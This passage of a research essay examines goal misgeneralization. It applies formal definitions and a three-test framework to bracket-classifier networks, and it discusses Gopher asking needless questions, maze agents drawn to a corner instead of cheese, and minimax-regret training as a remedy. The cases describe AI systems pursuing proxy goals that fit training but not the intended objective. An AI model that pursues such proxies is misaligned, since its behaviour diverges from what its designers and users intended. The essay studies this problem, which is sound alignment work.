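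Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, to do it well there. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally or want anything. The different goal must be a non-trivial task, because any behaviour perfectly performs the task of behaving exactly that way.

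The newest and most formal definition comes from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe training by a set of training distributions and a utility function U that scores the system's decisions. Training is ambiguous between U and another utility function Ũ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. The two functions diverge substantially if, on some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly under U. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it is optimal for U in training but, on new distributions, is optimal for Ũ and scores very badly under U.

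They prove that if training is ambiguous in this way, and may return any system that is optimal on the training distributions, then it may return one that misgeneralizes. A system that pursues Ũ everywhere is optimal in training, so nothing in training rules it out.

The bracket task meets these conditions. Let U give one point for each label that matches NESTED's, and let Ũ give one point for each label that matches EQUAL-COUNT's. On the training strings, the two functions reward the same answers. On strings like `))((`, a policy that gets a perfect score under Ũ scores zero under U.

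### Three tests and six cases

These definitions suggest three tests for a network that gives wrong answers in a new setting:

- **Feedback.** The labels or rewards in training were correct.
- **Competence.** The network still has the abilities that made it successful in training.
- **Objective.** One alternative objective describes the new behaviour, and pursuing it would also have succeeded in training.

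The last clause is stricter than the definitions, which require evidence of the other goal only in the new setting. But in all of Shah and colleagues' examples, the wrong goal also fits the training situations, and the proof by Friedl and colleagues depends on that fit. Without this clause, some ordinary breakdowns would count as new goals.

| Case | Feedback correct? | Competence kept? | One alternative objective? | Verdict |
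|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized sums | Yes | No | No | Capability failure |
| Clock and Pizza | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No failure |
| Parity-associative tracking | Yes | Partly | No | Partial capability failure |
| Single-stage sorting | Yes | Partly | None known | Probably a capability failure |
| EQUAL-COUNT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strongest candidate |
| FIRST-SYMBOL | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the mechanism | Undecided |

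All six pass the feedback test, because an exact rule supplied the labels. The other two tests do the sorting.

A network that has only memorized the sums in its training data has no method for solving new ones. Like the grid policy that had learned only one route, it is not a case of goal misgeneralization.

Clock and Pizza networks can both answer every sum in the table, so there is no wrong behaviour to explain. The errors that Zhong and colleagues saw in the Pizza network came from the damage they did by removing some of its circles.

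Parity-associative tracking shows why an objective attributed to a network has to fit its behaviour in training. Li and colleagues found that on some longer sequences, these networks still got the parity right but often got the order wrong. "Get the parity right" describes that behaviour well, and Friedl and colleagues' definition, read literally, would count it as goal misgeneralization, since the network does nearly as well as possible on parity and badly on the full order. But that objective doesn't fit training, where the networks got the order right almost every time. A network with only that objective could have chosen any of the three orders of three objects with the right parity, so it would have been right about a third of the time. These networks were computing the whole order, and on longer sequences the parity part of that computation stayed accurate for longer than the rest.

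Single-stage sorting looks similar. The networks confuse numbers that are close together, and Gatmiry and colleagues don't describe the errors as following any other ordering. On familiar lists, the networks often predict the right number even when their attention falls mostly on another one, so they do more than pick any nearby larger number. Adding a second attention head to each layer removed the failure at every width and initial weight size the researchers tried. This evidence fits a network that does the intended job with too little precision. That conclusion is only probable, because a list of the wrong numbers the networks wrote might still reveal a pattern.

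FIRST-SYMBOL is harder to classify because it does not fit the training labels, so it cannot be the rule those networks followed all along. If a leftover circuit takes over on unfamiliar strings, as Li and colleagues suspect in their bracket study, the network is falling back on a crude procedure, which is closer to a capability failure than to a wrong goal. If the networks instead require both equal counts and an opening bracket at the start, their rule fits every training label and the case passes all three tests. Both explanations can produce the same answers on the same strings, so only evidence about the mechanism could decide between them.

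### How strong is the case for EQUAL-COUNT?

Sixty-six of the 270 bracket networks answered True to every unfamiliar test string. That score alone is weak evidence that they could compare bracket counts, because all those strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a broken network that answered True to anything strange would have scored the same. But the networks answered False to familiar strings such as `)))(`, which are just as badly nested as `))((` but have unequal counts. A network has to be sensitive to the totals to accept one and reject the other, so these networks could still compare them.

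Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the network be capable of the intended task in the new setting. The evidence that these networks meet this requirement is weaker. Of the 66 networks, 61 had one layer, and no one-layer network learned NESTED. If a single layer of this size cannot check nesting, or cannot learn to, the one-layer networks' failure is a capability failure under this definition, although it would still be goal misgeneralization under Friedl and colleagues' definition.

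The five three-layer networks are better candidates, because 13 other networks of that depth scored at least 90% when graded by NESTED. This shows that networks of this design can follow NESTED, but it doesn't establish that these five can. A direct test would be to train them briefly on strings like `))((` and see whether they learn NESTED much faster than new networks do. The networks that form English questions already provide suggestive evidence of this kind. In one of them, a search found a working circuit for the intended rule at a stage when the full network followed that rule only 5% of the time.

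### Does a classifier have a goal?

A bracket network reads a string and outputs one label. It seems more natural to say that it has a rule than a goal, and the difference is more than wording.

Attributing a goal to a system helps to predict what it will do when circumstances change. If someone blocks its path, an agent with a goal should find another way to the same place. In the grid experiment, one target square explained paths from many starting points, which is why the goal-directed explanation did so well. A classifier offers no such evidence, because "it maximizes its score for matching EQUAL-COUNT" and "it computes EQUAL-COUNT" predict the same label for every string. Comparing p_agt with p_dev would therefore only return the η the researcher had chosen.

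The consequences also differ. A classifier's mistake produces one wrong label, but Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

The reply is that the same problem arises with or without a goal. Correct feedback fits more than one objective, and something other than the feedback determines which one the system learns. Friedl and colleagues' proof supports this. It contains no reference to wanting or planning, and they state that their results also apply to systems that are not agents. One of their examples is a classifier that learns to predict whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit this training data equally well, but they give different answers on code with faults too subtle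 for the engineer to notice.

The reply therefore succeeds on underdetermination, but it is more doubtful that the selection problem is the same. The proof assumes that training might return any system with optimal training behaviour, but real training is more likely to return some of these systems than others. With weight decay, one-layer bracket networks always learned EQUAL-COUNT and two-layer networks tended towards NESTED, though the labels were equally ambiguous for both.

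Agents are also subject to influences that classifiers are not. Langosco and colleagues expect a wrong goal to be easier to learn if it depends on simpler features or if it gives the agent success more often. Only the first could apply to brackets. They illustrate the second with an agent that collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Picking up keys had been a more frequent sign of progress in training than opening chests. A bracket network gets one label per string, so its training has no comparable signs of progress.

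EQUAL-COUNT therefore satisfies a purely behavioural definition of goal misgeneralization, but calling it a goal rather than a rule adds no predictions. The case is a good model of why correct feedback does not determine which rule a system learns, but a much poorer guide to which goals an agent would acquire or how much harm those goals would do.

### A language model that asks needless questions

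One of Shah and colleagues' examples lies between a classifier and an agent. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in its prompt. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the values of the two unknowns before giving the answer. Gopher then had to do the same for new expressions. Its weights did not change, so the ten dialogues served as its training.

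The new expressions had from zero to three unknowns. When there were one or three, Gopher asked for their values and then answered. When there were none, it still asked a question, although its prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, and after the user replied "6" it answered 8.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the behaviour as always asking the user at least one question before answering. The case passes all three tests. The sample dialogues were correct, Gopher could still do the arithmetic, and "ask at least one question, then answer" fits both the samples and the new dialogues. The expressions with one unknown rule out a rival explanation, "always ask two questions", which fitted the samples equally well.

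The example improves on the bracket task because a researcher can score Gopher's skill separately from its purpose. Its sums can be right even when its choice to ask a question is wrong. The objection about rules still partly applies, because the computer's first line was a question in every sample, and Gopher would produce the same dialogues if it were only copying that format. To show that asking a question was Gopher's goal, a researcher would have to make asking harder and see whether Gopher found another way to do it.

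### Two pulls inside a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

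The version trained with cheese in the top right five-by-five squares is especially useful because, in new mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes goes to the corner, and very occasionally gets stuck. An informal analysis compared this network's activations in two mazes to find the parts that influence the choice. The mazes differed by a single wall, so the way to the cheese was up in one and to the right in the other.

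One channel in the last convolutional layer (a channel is a grid of activations that respond to the same kind of pattern) differed strongly between familiar and unfamiliar mazes. In familiar mazes, when the channel's activity was high, the cheese almost always lay upwards, and the mouse went up. In unfamiliar mazes, the channel had the same effect on the mouse, which still moved up about 95% of the time when activity was high, but the cheese was usually somewhere else.

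An intervention supported this reading. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, altering the channel raised the network's success rate at finding the cheese from 40% to 52%. The gain was modest, and several other channels behaved similarly, so the pull towards the corner did not come from a single channel. The analysis suggests that many components each contribute to movement in a particular direction and that later layers add up these contributions, but it did not test that account for the network as a whole.

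If the account is right, the objective test has no simple answer for this agent. Its behaviour fits "go to the cheese" in some mazes and "go to the corner" in others, depending on which pull is stronger. The bracket networks are similar, since most of them didn't consistently follow either NESTED or EQUAL-COUNT. The label "goal misgeneralization" is easiest to apply when one objective accounts for nearly all of a system's behaviour.

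### How rare can the telling levels be?

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to change what the agent pursued. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how much smaller that share could be. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training (those where pursuing the proxy goal can reduce true reward), and suppose the return on each level ranges from 0 to 1.

An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and can be perfect on all the others, so its average training loss is at most α. Real training stops near the best average loss, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at an agent that pursues the proxy. For instance, with α = 1% and ε = 2%, training can stop even if the agent fails completely on every distinguishing level.

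Their remedy is to stop averaging. The regret of an agent on a level is

regret = best possible return − the agent's return.

In minimax-regret training, an adversary keeps choosing the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If following the proxy loses half the possible return on a distinguishing level, that whole loss counts, however rarely the level would come up at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels, so it cannot be following a proxy that loses more than ε on any such mixture.

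The experiments tested this with a mouse in three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and usually on a dish in the second, while the third had keys and chests. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also included 0% and 100%.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Levels drawn at random | The proxy won until α reached about 10% with the corner and with keys and chests, but only about 1% was needed with the dish |
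| Replaying sampled levels with high regret | With the corner, 1% was enough |
| Replaying and editing them, regret estimated | With the corner, 1% was enough, but with keys and chests it did worse than random levels |
| Replaying and editing them, regret calculated exactly | Largely avoided the proxy in all three mazes, at every α above zero |

The exception in the third row arose from how the method estimated regret. To avoid having to solve a level, it treated the highest return the agent had ever achieved there as the best possible. The agent rarely got a high return by luck on levels with many keys and few chests, so the method underestimated regret on them, and the adversary overlooked the levels that would have exposed the proxy.

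The adversary also needs a source of distinguishing levels. When α was zero, replay could not help, because it only repeats levels that have already come up. The edits in the main experiments did not help either, because they never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could make that change, the method prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0.

Bracket training corresponds to α = 0 because its source excluded every string on which the rules disagree. An editor that reordered brackets would soon turn `(())` into `))((`, and the exact rule would label it correctly. Regret would also be easy to calculate, because the best possible score on any string is known. Algorithmic tasks thus offer reliable labels and easily calculated regret, the conditions that are hardest to meet elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to assume that the reward stays reliable on rare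 levels, which they accept may not be true in practice.

### What algorithmic tasks leave out

None of the algorithmic networks had to plan. A sorting network writes its answer one number at a time, and each number helps determine the next step, but only one continuation is ever correct. Researchers therefore can't block one route to the result and see whether the network takes another.

These networks also don't change the inputs they are tested on. A network that gets better at labelling brackets does not make strings like `))((` more common. In an example from Shah and colleagues, by contrast, an agent's own skill created the situation in which two goals differed. The agent got reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While it was still unskilled, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" called for much the same behaviour. As it improved,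 it cut down nearly everything and then went a long time with almost no reward before learning to chop sustainably.

Longer episodes can also separate goals. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often gone after the early part, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. The algorithmic networks mostly lost accuracy on longer inputs, whereas this agent remained skilful but kept collecting shields after they had stopped being useful.

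The most serious gap is that algorithmic tasks seldom offer a measure of competence separate from the rule. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities and goals are hard to disentangle in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, they can equate capability with understanding how the environment works, and the goal with the reward. In CoinRun, they could count how often the agent died or got stuck separately from how often it missed the coin. For a bracket network, only the label is available. Its skill at comparing totals is also the rule it is thought to follow, so tests of its competence and its objective largely rely on the same evidence.

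Question formation comes closest to filling this gap. A network can write a fluent question that begins with the wrong auxiliary, or something that is not a question at all. In most of McCoy and colleagues' designs, nearly all outputs began with one of the sentence's two auxiliaries. Both rules require this, so a general breakdown could not explain a low score for the intended rule. A bracket task could include a similar check by having the network produce a second output that both rules require, such as the difference between the two totals.
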